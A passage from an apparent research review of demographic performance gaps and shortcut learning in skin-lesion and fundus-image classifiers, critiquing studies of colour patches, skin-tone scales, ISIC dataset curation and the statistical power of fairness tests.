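By contrast, the coloured patches that clinics use to calibrate colour appear only with benign lesions in the ISIC images studied by Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021). In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, they found patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. A program that detected only patches could therefore correctly label 41% of all the images as benign.

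Nauta and colleagues tested whether a standard classifier relied on patches in the images by editing the test images and leaving the trained model unchanged. They cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones, then dropped the images in which a patch covered part of the lesion, leaving 361 malignant images. They also removed patches from benign images and used a second network to fill the holes with realistic skin. The classifier relied partly on the patch when it classified a lesion as benign, and adding patches to images of malignant lesions significantly increased the number it misdiagnosed.

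This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because only the patch changed. To fix the problem, they painted the patches out of the training images and retrained the classifier.

The patches probably come from the Study of Nevi in Children (SONIC), an American study of schoolchildren's moles whose photographs are in the ISIC archive. Comparing the recorded ages of patients with and without patches would confirm this. If so, a patch in these data indicates both a young patient and a benign lesion.

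Such patches alone could produce an age gap. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.80 at every age without patches. Suppose also that 40% of the benign images from younger patients contain a patch, and the model scores all of these below every malignant lesion. The AUC for younger patients is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.88, while for older patients it stays at 0.80. Raumanns and colleagues removed duplicates and repeated patients from their ISIC images but not artefacts, so patches may account for part of the advantage they found for the youngest band, but they can hardly explain the same advantage on Brazilian smartphone photographs.

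The patch also makes it hard to tell demographic shortcuts from other kinds. Because the patch predicts age, a probe would show that the model encodes age. Adversarial training against age would discourage the model from using the patch, and the age gap might narrow. Shortcut testing, which Brown and colleagues used on their acne classifier, could therefore indicate an age shortcut in a model that had learned nothing about young skin.

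That report would be correct in one sense, because reducing the encoding of age would have made the model fairer by age, but it would mislead readers about who is at risk. Melanoma is rare in children, so a low score for a child's mole is usually right even if the model gives it for a bad reason. The patient in danger is an adult with melanoma at a clinic that puts a colour patch in every photograph. Comparing age groups at a clinic without patches would not reveal this risk.

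Editing the images as Nauta and colleagues did can separate the two causes. If painting the patches out of children's photographs raises their cancer scores to the level of similar moles in adults, the model was using the patches. If the children's scores stay lower, the model is also using something about young skin. The question of whether it should use such features arises only in this second case.

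## Skin tone and race in dermatology AI

Few public collections of skin images record the patient's skin tone, so researchers comparing dark and light skin often have to estimate tone from the image or use race or country instead. This choice can reverse the result, because the same model on the same test images can seem to perform worse for darker skin but better for non-white patients.

### Race, ethnicity, origin and tone

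Self-reported race is the category a patient picks on a form, such as white, Black or Asian. Ethnicity refers to shared culture or ancestry, and US clinics usually ask about Hispanic ethnicity separately from race. Geographic origin is where the patient comes from, though researchers often know only where the clinic is. Skin tone is the colour of the skin, which varies across one person's body and changes with sun exposure.

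Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, recruited 64 patients at a New York cancer centre, including 10 to 12 with each of the six Fitzpatrick skin types described below. The ten patients with type IV included four white, two Black, one Asian and one American Indian patient. The 38 white patients ranged from type I to type V.

Country is an even rougher guide. For their meta-analysis, Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, allowed reviewers to infer skin type from a study's location, with Taiwan as types III–IV. They then compared types I–III with types IV–VI, so a typical Taiwanese patient could belong on either side of the line. (For the pooled comparison, they did require separate results for each group.)

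Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, advise against using racial categories as biological substitutes for pigmentation. Race can still matter for other reasons. In the US, patients with darker skin tend to be diagnosed with skin cancer later, so a gap between races may partly reflect more advanced disease.

### Three ways to grade skin

| Scale | What it measures | Who assigns it | Agreement |
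|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick, types I–VI | How skin burns and tans | A dermatologist, after asking the patient | People guessing from dermoscopic images matched the dermatologist 55.8% of the time |
| Monk, 10 shades | Visible tone | A rater comparing skin with colour swatches | Kappa 0.75 between two raters in the clinic |
| Individual typology angle (ITA) | Lightness and yellowness | A colorimeter held against the skin, or software reading a picture | 0.98 between repeated colorimeter readings; 0.00 to 0.19 between colorimeter and dermoscopic images |

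The agreement figures for all three scales come from Weir and colleagues. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the ITA figures can be read in much the same way.

The Fitzpatrick scale classifies skin by its reaction to the sun rather than its colour, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) notes that the scale originally described how mostly white populations respond to the sun. In many datasets, however, someone guessed the Fitzpatrick type from a photograph. When 1,327 users of a labelling app did this in Weir and colleagues' study, their majority answer was right for 80% of type VI but only 36% of type IV. A classifier in *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature* was also imprecise, agreeing exactly with a dermatologist on 45.7% of pictures and coming within one type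 on 90.7%. Such labels can separate type I from type VI, but they are unreliable at the line between III and IV, where many studies divide their patients.

The Monk scale grades skin colour, but lighting affects the result. In Weir and colleagues' study, a rater grading photographs taken under white light chose shades that were on average 0.7 steps lighter than in the clinic.

ITA replaces the rater with a formula:

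ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180° / π

L is lightness from 0 to 100 and b is yellowness. Skin with L = 65 and b = 15 has an ITA of 45°, which counts as light. If a dimmer photograph lowers L to 55, the same skin has an ITA of 18° and counts as tanned. This sensitivity helps explain why ITA is so consistent when measured with a colorimeter but nearly useless when calculated from dermoscopic images. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), which graded 42,313 ordinary photographs of people on the Monk scale, methods based on simple colour measurements also did not generalise reliably.

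### One model with two opposite gaps

Wong, Ratliff and colleagues (2022), in *Use of convolutional neural networks in skin lesion analysis*, trained a model at Duke University to tell malignant from benign lesions, mostly in smartphone photographs. Two raters who didn't know the patients' race graded skin tone from the images, and race came from medical records. On 488 test images, the two comparisons pointed in opposite directions:

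| Group | Images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 359 | 0.799 |
| Medium or dark skin | 129 | 0.756 |
| White patients | 460 | 0.780 |
| Non-white patients | 28 | 0.896 |

These results can both be true because the groups contain different people. Only 28 images were of non-white patients, so at least 101 of the 129 images of medium or dark skin came from white patients. The comparison by tone is therefore largely between white patients with lighter and darker skin. The model could do worse on white patients with darker skin and still do well on the few non-white patients.

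Only 4 of the 28 lesions were malignant, so the AUC is calculated from 4 × 24 = 96 pairs of one malignant and one benign lesion. The model ranked 86 of these pairs correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.896. If the model had ranked one of the four cancers 12 places lower among the benign lesions, the AUC would have been 0.77, below the figure for white patients. The 95% margin of error is roughly 0.2 either way.

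The study also doesn't establish a gap by skin tone in either direction. About half of the test lesions were malignant, so the difference of 0.043 has a margin of error of nearly 0.1. Wong and colleagues themselves warn about the size of the non-white group.

Case mix could also raise the AUC for non-white patients. In the data used to develop the model, 59% of lesions from white patients were malignant, compared with 11% from Black patients. Dermatologists may have biopsied different kinds of lesion in the two groups, and a model can easily rank benign lesions that look nothing like cancer below malignant ones.

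### What the larger comparisons found

One early study found no disadvantage for dark skin. In *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (2019, followed by a conference paper in 2020), Kinyanjui, Odonga and colleagues used software to outline the healthy skin in each picture and calculate its ITA, then compared accuracy across eight tone categories. Accuracy did not change with tone on 10,015 dermoscopic images from ISIC 2018.

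On 4,467 ordinary photographs, the classifier's accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points for each one-degree increase in ITA (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.3). Higher angles mean lighter skin, so the classifier was about 8 points more accurate at 10° than at 50°. The confidence interval for these photographs excludes zero, although Kinyanjui and colleagues report no particular trend in either dataset.

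The dermoscopic result is weak evidence that the classifier was fair. Most images had an ITA between 34.5° and 48°, so there were few of dark skin. Weir and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the ITA values. Kinyanjui and colleagues give an average ITA error of only 0.4°, but this is the error from outlining the skin automatically instead of by hand, and doesn't include errors in the image's colours.

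The best-known evidence of a gap comes from Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*. They searched Stanford records for biopsied lesions from patients who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino, and assigned Fitzpatrick types from clinic notes and photographs. They matched lesions on type V–VI skin with lesions on type I–II skin by diagnosis where possible, and by the patient's sex and approximate age. The matched set had 48 cancers on dark skin and 49 on light skin, and 159 benign lesions in each group.

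They tested three existing classifiers and then fine-tuned two of them, meaning that they continued the training on some of the new images:

| Classifier | AUC, light / dark | Sensitivity, light / dark | AUC after fine-tuning, light / dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 / 0.55 | 41% / 12% | Not tested |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 / 0.50 | 69% / 23% | 0.72 / 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 / 0.57 | Very low in both | 0.74 / 0.77 |

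The differences in sensitivity are large and statistically significant, but the AUC gaps are less certain. Confidence intervals in an earlier report, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues, 2021), suggest that only the gap for HAM 10000 is clearly larger than chance would produce. ModelDerm's gap disappeared when the researchers left out uncommon diseases (AUC 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark skin). Its developers trained it on white and Asian patients, while the other two classifiers were trained mostly on white patients.

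Across six studies, Tjiu and Lu's meta-analysis found a pooled AUC of 0.89 for skin types I–III and 0.82 for types IV–VI. It also found an AUC of 0.90 in specialist clinics and 0.81 for smartphone use. If a larger share of the images of dark skin came from phones, part of the gap between skin types would be due to the camera.

In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) studied a Google model that chooses among 419 skin conditions and found, in contrast, that its errors were related to the type of condition but not to age, sex or Fitzpatrick skin type. When they resampled clinicians' photographs to match the mix of conditions in the model's development data, the share of cases with the right diagnosis among its top three answers rose from 74% to 84%.

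However, only 63 of the patients had type V or VI skin. The margin of error on the model's accuracy for them is about 11 points, so the study could have missed a gap as large as the effect of case mix. Unlike most classifiers, the model also receives the patient's estimated skin type as an input.

### Foundation models and language models

Foundation models learn from very large collections of images, and developers then adapt them to particular tasks. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) compared four networks on the Stanford images. DermLIP and MONET learned from skin images paired with text, DINOv3 from general photographs, and the fourth from skin-cancer images. The researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its features.

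Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on malignant and benign lesions, differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst of three skin-tone groups. This gap can't be negative, and each group had only 55 to 77 test images, so chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.12 even if a model's true balanced accuracy were 0.6 in every group. The worst group was the lightest for the cancer-trained network and the darkest for DINOv3. These results are compatible with no tone gap or a fairly large one.

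Kunwor and colleagues conclude that the mix of diseases matters more than skin tone, because the cancer-trained network's balanced accuracy fell from 0.62 on familiar cancers to 0.21 on a collection consisting mostly of other conditions, such as rashes and infections. But that drop comes from sorting images into seven or eight categories, while the skin tone gap comes from a yes-or-no question, so the two figures don't show how much each factor contributes to a single gap.

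Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026), in *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, tested a general language model that OpenAI released in December 2025. They gave it 460 lesions, 92 from each of five skin-tone groups, and asked whether each was malignant. They report broadly consistent performance. Their own figures for dermoscopic images alone show something else, once one works back from the published rates to the number of lesions:

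| Skin tone | Malignant lesions flagged | Benign lesions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two darkest groups | 70 of 86 (81%) | 49 of 98 (50%) |
| Three lighter groups | 60 of 144 (42%) | 54 of 132 (41%) |

The model detected almost twice as large a share of cancers on darker skin as on lighter skin, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. On lighter skin, it flagged malignant and benign lesions about equally often, so its answers there were nearly worthless. Frederickson and colleagues found no significant differences in F1 after correcting for multiple comparisons.

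Weir and colleagues also found higher scores on dark skin. They ran ADAE, which won a 2020 melanoma-detection contest, on 587 lesions that dermatologists had judged harmless. Average scores were highest for Monk shades 8 and 9, which could mean more false alarms. The sample contained no known melanomas, so the study couldn't test whether ADAE misses more of them on dark skin.

The researchers also suggest that the Monk scale detects such differences better than the Fitzpatrick scale, because the score distributions of distant Monk shades differed more. But small groups inflate the measured difference, which is the largest vertical distance between two cumulative curves. By chance alone, this distance averages almost 0.3 for groups of 11 and 53 lesions, the sizes for the darkest and lightest Monk shades, and 0.13 for the corresponding Fitzpatrick groups.

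### Are these gaps shortcuts?

Radiologists were surprised that a network could identify race from a chest X-ray. But skin tone is visible in a photograph of skin, so we learn very little from finding it in a model's features.

A model could easily learn to treat dark skin as a sign of low risk. In the Duke data, 59% of lesions on light skin were malignant, compared with 15% of those on dark skin. Such a model would miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms on dark skin.

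DeepDerm's errors on the Stanford images fit that pattern. The F1 scores in the 2021 report imply that it flagged about 63% of benign lesions on light skin and 32% on dark skin, while the share of cancers it flagged fell from 69% on light skin to 23% on dark skin. But uniformly lowering the model's scores for dark skin wouldn't reduce the AUC within that group, where DeepDerm's AUC was no better than guessing. Something else must also have gone wrong, unless the AUC gap was chance. The low scores could also come from unfamiliar images rather than a learned link between dark skin and harmless lesions. GPT-5.2 and ADAE erred in the other direction, so no single rule about dark skin explains all three models' errors.

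There are at least three other explanations. Models may have been trained on too few images of cancers on dark skin to recognize them. The lesions may also look different on dark skin, as Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026) note about skin conditions in general in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*. Redness, for instance, is harder to capture in photographs of dark skin. Finally, the mix of cases may differ. Melanomas of the palms, soles and nails make up a larger share of melanomas in people with darker skin, and dermatologists use different criteria to assess lesions at these sites.

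Daneshjou and colleagues' matching makes case mix an unlikely explanation for the whole of their gap. Their results from dermatologists support the idea that cancers are harder to recognise on dark skin. Among common diseases, three dermatologists judging the photographs by majority vote found 93% of cancers on light skin and 62% on dark skin (P = 0.0096). Doctors also know that skin cancer is rarer in dark-skinned patients, though, so they may have used the same kind of rule as a model. (For all diseases together, the figures were 72% and 59%. The published P value of about 10⁻⁵ can't be right for so few cancers; it should be about 0.2.)

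Fine-tuning closed the gap, which Daneshjou and colleagues take as evidence that the models lacked diverse training data. But cancer was about equally common on light and dark skin in the new images, so besides adding diverse examples, fine-tuning would have weakened any shortcut that treated dark skin as a sign of low risk.

The same researchers also retrained DeepDerm with three methods meant to equalize performance across groups, and the gap remained. This result doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because they had no skin types for the training images and grouped them by source instead.

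A better experiment would separately vary the number of dark-skin images in the training data and how common cancer is among them, making it either as common as on light skin or much rarer. If the performance gap depends mostly on the number of images, the models lacked examples, but if it depends mostly on how common cancer is, they probably learned a shortcut. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* set out to train separate models for light and dark skin on equal numbers of images, which removes both causes. Any remaining gap would point to differences in appearance, case mix or image quality.

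Another test would be to recolour the healthy skin around a lesion and check whether the score changes, much as Nauta and colleagues did with coloured patches. Darkening the skin also reduces its contrast with a brown lesion, which could itself change the score, so dermatologists would have to read the edited images too.

No published study appears to have used either the varied training sets or the recolouring test to explain a skin-tone gap in cancer detection. In October 2026, Pham and colleagues still considered it difficult to separate the effect of pigmentation from the effects of lesion mix, body site, image capture and sampling. Varying the training sets would probably require several hundred biopsy-confirmed cancers on dark skin, but the Stanford collection has only 48.

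## What ISIC and other public skin-image datasets can test

A large collection of skin images can contain few cancers. Researchers can use only patients who have cancer to measure how often a model misses it, so the number of cancers in each group limits what they can learn about differences in miss rates between groups.

### The ISIC releases

ISIC has published training images for most of its contests:

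| Release | Training images | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 900 | 19% |
| 2017 | 2,000 | 18.7% |
| 2018 (HAM10000) | 10,015 | 16% |
| 2019 | 25,331 | 17.9% |
| 2020 | 33,126 | 1.8% |
| 2024 | 401,059 | 0.1% |

These shares don't all cover the same diseases. The 2016 and 2017 figures from *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) and the 2019 count of 4,522 from *Federated and Transfer Learning Methods for the Classification of Melanoma* include only melanoma. The 16% for HAM10000 comes from *Comparison of Deep Learning and Machine Learning Models and Frameworks* (2022), which counts all cancerous images. Under Zong and colleagues' labels, which treat basal cell carcinoma as benign, the HAM10000 share is about 14.5%.

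The melanoma share fell so sharply in 2020 because ISIC designed that year's release to let a program compare a suspicious mole with the patient's other moles, as dermatologists do. Earlier releases didn't allow this. Six centres collected images of an average of 16 lesions per patient from 2,056 patients (Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues, 2021, *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas*). Only 428 of those patients had a melanoma, and they had 584 melanomas in total.

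The releases also overlap. According to ISIC, the 2019 set contains HAM10000 and collections from Barcelona and New York. The five training sets up to 2020 total 71,372 images, but a merged version without duplicates has only 56,987. The 2020 set alone includes 425 exact duplicates because of a clerical error. *Double-Condensing Attention Condenser* reports 581 melanomas in that set without the duplicates.

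For each 2020 image, ISIC provides the patient's sex, approximate age and identifier, and the lesion's location on the body. It doesn't provide race or skin tone.

### From 81,155 images to 35,884

The curation that Raumanns and colleagues carried out before their experiments shows how much of the archive is repetition:

| Step | Images left | Benign | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermoscopic images in the archive | 81,155 | – | – |
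| Keep those labelled benign or malignant | 71,035 | 62,439 | 8,596 |
| Drop those without an age | 70,843 | 62,291 | 8,552 |
| Drop identical files | 69,982 | 61,472 | 8,510 |
| Drop repeated images of a patient | 35,884 | 28,810 | 7,074 |

Excluding images with no recorded age removed almost no data. The last step, excluding repeated images of the same patient, accounted for three-quarters of all the images removed, most of them benign. It removed 53% of the benign images but only 17% of the malignant ones, because patients under surveillance have many harmless moles photographed. If it left one image per patient, at most 2,056 of the 33,126 images in ISIC 2020 remained.

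Even the cleaned set may contain duplicate images and repeated patients. The team found duplicates by comparing a fingerprint of each file, which misses cropped or resized copies. They found repeated patients by identifier, but the official 2019 metadata has identifiers for lesions and not for patients.

Having many images per patient affects testing as well as training. Unless developers split ISIC 2020 by patient, nearly everyone in the test set will also have moles in the training set. Repeated patients can also make a test set seem to include more people than it does. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking for Skin Cancer*, describe ISIC's 10,982 test images from 2020 as 10,982 participants. At 16 images per person, those images would come from about 700 people.

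### What "No Finding" stands for

On ISIC 2020, Yang and colleagues reported gaps of under 2 percentage points for "No Finding", a label from chest X-rays. Every ISIC image shows a lesion, and neither the article's main text nor the guide to its code, YyzHarry's *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, defines "No Finding" for skin.

The most likely meaning is still "benign", since ISIC 2020 labels every image benign or malignant. All the malignant lesions are melanomas, so under that reading the FPR would be the share of melanomas that the model classifies as benign.

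"No Finding" could also mean a lesion that nobody biopsied. The dataset has 31,118 of those, which leaves 584 melanomas and 1,424 benign lesions that were biopsied. The FPR would then mostly describe benign lesions that had looked suspicious to a doctor, so a small gap between groups would be weak evidence about missed cancer.

The "benign" category includes severely abnormal moles, and about 96% of the benign lesions never had a biopsy. For most of these, either clinicians had seen no malignant change over at least six months or experts had agreed on the label. Two reviewers then searched for errors in sets of 30 images, typically spending 4 to 11 seconds on a set that contained an error, and removed 2.7% of the images they reviewed. If doctors biopsy older patients more readily than younger ones, the benign labels will be more reliable for the older patients.

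### Can a 2-point gap be told from a 10-point gap?

ISIC keeps the labels of its official test images private, so Yang and colleagues set aside 15% of the public images for testing. If "No Finding" means benign, that test set contains at most about 88 melanomas.

*Melanoma Prediction Kaggle Contest*, a contestant's blog, reports that 62.33% of the malignant images in the public set are of men. This implies 364 melanomas in men and 220 in women, or about 55 and 33 in the test set.

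The published figures don't include the number of melanomas in each age band, so the counts have to be estimated. Patients with melanoma were 57.7 years old on average, and the standard deviation of age in the whole dataset is about 14 years. If the ages of patients with melanoma follow a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, the test set has about 9 melanomas in the 18–40 band, 40 in the 40–60 band and 33 in the 60–80 band.

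The 95% margin of error for a gap between two groups is roughly

1.96 × √( r × (1 − r) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

where r is the FPR, assumed to be about the same in both groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of melanomas. The article doesn't state the FPR itself, so the table tries three values:

| FPR | Margin, men against women | Margin, 18–40 against 60–80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±13 points | ±22 points |
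| 20% | ±17 points | ±29 points |
| 50% | ±22 points | ±37 points |

With an FPR of 20%, an observed gap of 2 points between men and women has an interval from −15 to 19 points, which includes no gap and a 10-point gap against either sex. A test of this size would show a gap of less than 2 points about one time in five if there were no true gap, and about one time in ten if the true gap were 10 points. The reported result is thus only weak evidence for equality over a 10-point gap. It is even less informative about age, though the formula is crude with only nine cases.

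The formula also fails when the FPR is near 0 or 100%, and F1 thresholds may well have pushed these models towards calling everything benign. Even if a model missed all 33 melanomas in women, an observed FPR of 100%, its true FPR for women could be as low as 91%. If it missed all nine melanomas in young adults, its true FPR for that group could be as low as 72%.

Yang and colleagues averaged three training runs, but this doesn't reduce the error from having few test patients if all three runs used the same ones. With a different test set for each run, the margin of error on the gap between the sexes would still be about 10 points at an FPR of 20%. If instead "No Finding" meant an unbiopsied lesion, there would be about 300 lesions rather than 88, and the margin would be about 9 points.

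Researchers can do much better with public data. In cross-validation, they divide the images into several parts and train several models, testing each on the part it hasn't seen, so every cancer counts once. At an FPR of 20%, the margins for a sex gap would be:

| Cancers used for testing | Men | Women | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2020, 15% | 55 | 33 | ±17 points |
| ISIC 2020, all | 364 | 220 | ±7 points |
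| Raumanns and colleagues' curated set, 15% | 609 | 452 | ±5 points |
| Raumanns and colleagues' curated set, all | 4,062 | 3,012 | ±2 points |

The 2020 margins are slightly optimistic, because some patients had several melanomas and a model may make the same mistake on all of them.

### Patients and clinics that ISIC leaves out

Yang and colleagues dropped patients under 18 and over 80 because each group was small. These patients and those whose age or sex was missing account for only 867 images. But Raumanns and colleagues found the lowest AUC in patients over 80 in every training mix, so excluding them left Yang and colleagues unable to detect the most likely weakness.

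Researchers can't use ISIC 2020 to test for racial gaps, and testing for gaps by skin tone is hardly easier. A public copy of the archive's metadata, *isic2016 2020 metadata*, has no column for race, and its column for Fitzpatrick skin type is only useful if clinics fill it in. Wen, Khan and colleagues (2022) reviewed 21 open collections with 106,950 images in *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*. They found skin type recorded for only about 2% of the images and ethnicity for even fewer.

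*MST-AI*, which estimates skin colour from ISIC images, reports that only part of the archive has detailed annotations, including age and sex. Estimating skin tone from the images supplies missing labels, but Weir and colleagues found that colour values from dermoscopic images hardly agreed with measurements of the skin.

Dominique and colleagues had the same shortage when they tested the three best models from the 2020 contest. To compare skin types, they used PROVE-AI, a set of 603 images from New York with 95 melanomas. It had so few patients with types IV to VI that they could compare only types I and II, both light skin. Rotemberg and colleagues warn that models trained on such images may overdiagnose or underdiagnose melanoma in darker skin.

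The archive also can't show how a classifier would perform on ordinary patients. Most of the 2020 images come from referral clinics for high-risk patients, and a fifth of patients had at least one melanoma. The main exception is an Australian study that recruited people from the electoral roll. Clinicians often chose which lesions to photograph, and the organisers excluded anyone with fewer than three suitable images. The organisers also left out basal cell carcinoma, so a model could look fair on ISIC 2020 and still miss the most common skin cancer more often in one group.

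### Mixed collection sites

Training a model on ISIC 2019 and testing it on ISIC 2020, or the reverse, is not a fully external test, because many of the images in both years come from the same clinics in New York, Barcelona and Vienna. Athens supplied images only for the 2020 test set, whose labels are private.

The sites also differ in ways that could reveal the diagnosis. For the 2020 set, the New York site searched its records for patients with a biopsy-confirmed melanoma, while the Vienna site searched for anyone with at least three dermoscopic images. The New York site used camera or smartphone attachments, and the Vienna and Barcelona sites used a dedicated imaging system. A model could therefore use signs of the equipment in an image to help predict the patient's melanoma risk, without using the lesion itself.

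Contestants found one such cue in the images' original width and height, which helped predict whether a lesion was malignant, according to the *Melanoma Prediction Kaggle Contest* blog. Some of the networks in ADAE, the winning entry, took image size, age and sex as inputs. ADAE therefore doesn't have to infer age or sex from the picture, so Dominique and colleagues' audit of it is a poor test of the shortcut explanation.

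Visible artefacts are also common. *Federated generative prompt learning with vision foundation models* grouped the 25,331 images in ISIC 2019 by artefact. Only 4,732 were in the "clean" group, while 8,970 were in the hair group and 1,158 in the ruler group.

Because the metadata lists the contributing institution, researchers could train a model on four of the five sites in the ISIC 2020 dataset and test it on the fifth. An average site has about 117 melanomas, so the measured difference in sensitivity between men and women would have a margin of error of ±15 percentage points at a false positive rate of 20%. A gap that appeared only at the new site would also be hard to explain, because the cameras, patients and biopsy habits would all be different.

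Comparing datasets from two countries has the same problem. Wu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *Test-fairness deep learning with influence score*, trained a classifier on ASAN, a collection mainly from South Korea, and found that it did much worse on ISIC 2019. They caution that such a drop may come from differences between the data sources and isn't proof of bias against a group. To reduce the gap, they remove the features that best predict which dataset an image came from. Those features may reflect the camera as much as the patients, so a smaller gap afterwards wouldn't show that ethnicity had caused the original one.

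### Other datasets and the five claims

Researchers can test whether models encode a group, and whether predictions use that information, on harmless moles as well as on cancers. They only need many images and a record of each patient's group. The other three claims concern errors, so they need many cancers in every group. The table uses that distinction to judge what each dataset is good for:

| Dataset | Gap exists | Group encoded | Predictions use it | Use causes gap | Removal helps, also elsewhere |
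|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2020 | Only large gaps, by age and sex | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Curated ISIC archive | Yes for sex, less surely for age | Yes | Yes | Partly, by varying the patient mix | At home |
| HAM10000 | Roughly for sex, poorly for age | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Weakly, at home |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Roughly, by skin type | Yes | Yes | No | At home; DDI could be the new site |
| DDI | Only large gaps, by skin tone | Weakly | With models trained elsewhere | No | As a new site |
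| PAD-UFES-20 | Yes for sex, less surely for age | Weakly | With models trained elsewhere | No | As a new site |
| SCIN | By skin tone, for common conditions | Yes | Yes | No | Not for cancer |
| ISIC 2024 | Only large gaps, by age and sex | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A hospital department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland collected the HAM10000 images over 20 years. Some of the Vienna images date from before digital cameras were common, so the date of an image could also vary with the diagnosis.

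Fitzpatrick17k consists of photographs from online atlases. Annotators judged skin type from the photographs, and the dataset includes no age or sex data. Daneshjou and colleagues assembled DDI at Stanford. Its matched set has 48 cancers on dark skin and 49 on light skin, so at a miss rate of 20%, the difference in miss rates between the two groups has a margin of error of ±16 percentage points. SCIN contains photographs, mostly of rashes and other common conditions, that internet users in the US sent to Google researchers.

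PAD-UFES-20, the Brazilian smartphone collection, is more useful than its size suggests. Of its 2,298 records, 804 lack the patient's sex. After Raumanns and colleagues dropped those and every lesion without a biopsy, 1,179 remained. These include 432 cancers in men and 401 in women, enough for a margin of ±5 points. Raumanns and colleagues counted actinic keratosis as benign, but Zong and colleagues counted it as malignant in HAM10000. An external test using both datasets would first need a single definition.

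ISIC 2024 has twelve times as many images as the 2020 set but fewer cancers, with only 393 malignant lesions, according to *Data & Exploratory Analysis*. The paper also reports that sex is missing for 2.87% of the images and age for 0.70%. A 15% test set would have about 59 cancers, fewer than the same share of the 2020 set. The images are cropped from photographs of the whole body, so they aren't a substitute for dermoscopic images.

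Two other releases are more promising. ISIC-DICM-17K has 8,530 images of melanoma and 8,530 other images, with clinical metadata. A 15% test set would have about 1,280 melanomas, and if half were in women, the margin of error for a sex gap would be about ±4 points. But the images come from the ISIC archive, so they can't serve as an external test for a model trained on ISIC. MILK10k, which ISIC released with a contest on 11 diagnoses, pairs a dermoscopic image with a close-up photograph of the same lesion. If a gap between two groups appears in only one kind of image, the cause is more likely to be how the pictures were taken than the patients' disease.

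### When a study finds no gap

In *Do not smile when acquiring consumer selfies for multi-attribute skin profiling*, Hartmann, Müller and colleagues (2026) trained models to grade eight cosmetic features, such as wrinkles and acne, in selfies. They sorted the test images into six skin-tone categories using the individual typology angle (ITA) of the cheeks, and compared the darkest category with the other five. After correcting for eight comparisons, they found no significant difference for any feature.

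The darkest category had only 28 to 47 images per test. For pigment spots, graded from 0 to 10, the average error was about a quarter lower on 34 dark-skinned faces (1.65) than on the rest (2.23), but the difference wasn't significant (P = 0.062 before correction and 0.49 after). A gap of the same size against dark skin would have been just as easy to miss.

The published figures also indicate how large a gap the study could have detected. A difference of 0.58 with a P value of 0.062 implies a standard error of about 0.31. With eight comparisons, the strongest result needs a P value below 0.00625, which requires a difference of about 0.85. The study would have had an 80% chance of finding a gap if the true difference were about 1.1, or half the average error. For shine, the models had an F1 of 0.56 on dark skin, compared with 0.65 overall, but with 47 dark-skinned faces this could also be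 chance.

Lighting probably made the comparison even less reliable. The researchers judged 93.5% of all participants to be Caucasian, yet ITA put about a fifth of the test images in the two darkest categories. Many of those images must show light-skinned people in dim rooms. If some of them are in the darkest category, they could hide a real difference by skin tone.

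## Age, sex and ethnicity gaps in fundus-image classifiers

Fundus-image classifiers usually do about equally well on men and women, but their results can differ widely by age and ethnicity. When Yang and colleagues trained models to detect retinopathy on the public dataset ODIR, the false negative rate differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, but by only 3 points between women and men.

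### Which age group did the ODIR model miss?

Neither the article's text nor the figure caption in the preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, gives the age group in which the model missed more patients, young or older. The direction matters because the likely causes differ. Diabetes usually takes years to damage the retina, so retinopathy is rarer in young diabetics, and a model with a single threshold tends to miss more cases where a disease is rarer. A model that uses a young-looking retina as a sign of health would also miss young patients. If the model missed more older patients, a likelier cause is that cataracts blurred their photographs.

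The size of the gap is uncertain too. According to the caption, each subgroup had at least 100 samples, but only samples with retinopathy count towards the FNR. If the test set had 20 such images from young adults and the model missed half of them, the margin of error on that rate alone would be 22 percentage points either way.

Yang and colleagues report that methods designed to remove shortcuts could narrow the gap on ODIR with little loss of AUC. As with chest X-rays, this doesn't show what caused the gap. They published correlations between encoding and fairness gaps only for chest X-rays. Nobody appears to have tested whether a shortcut causes the gap on ODIR.

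### High blood pressure in UK Biobank

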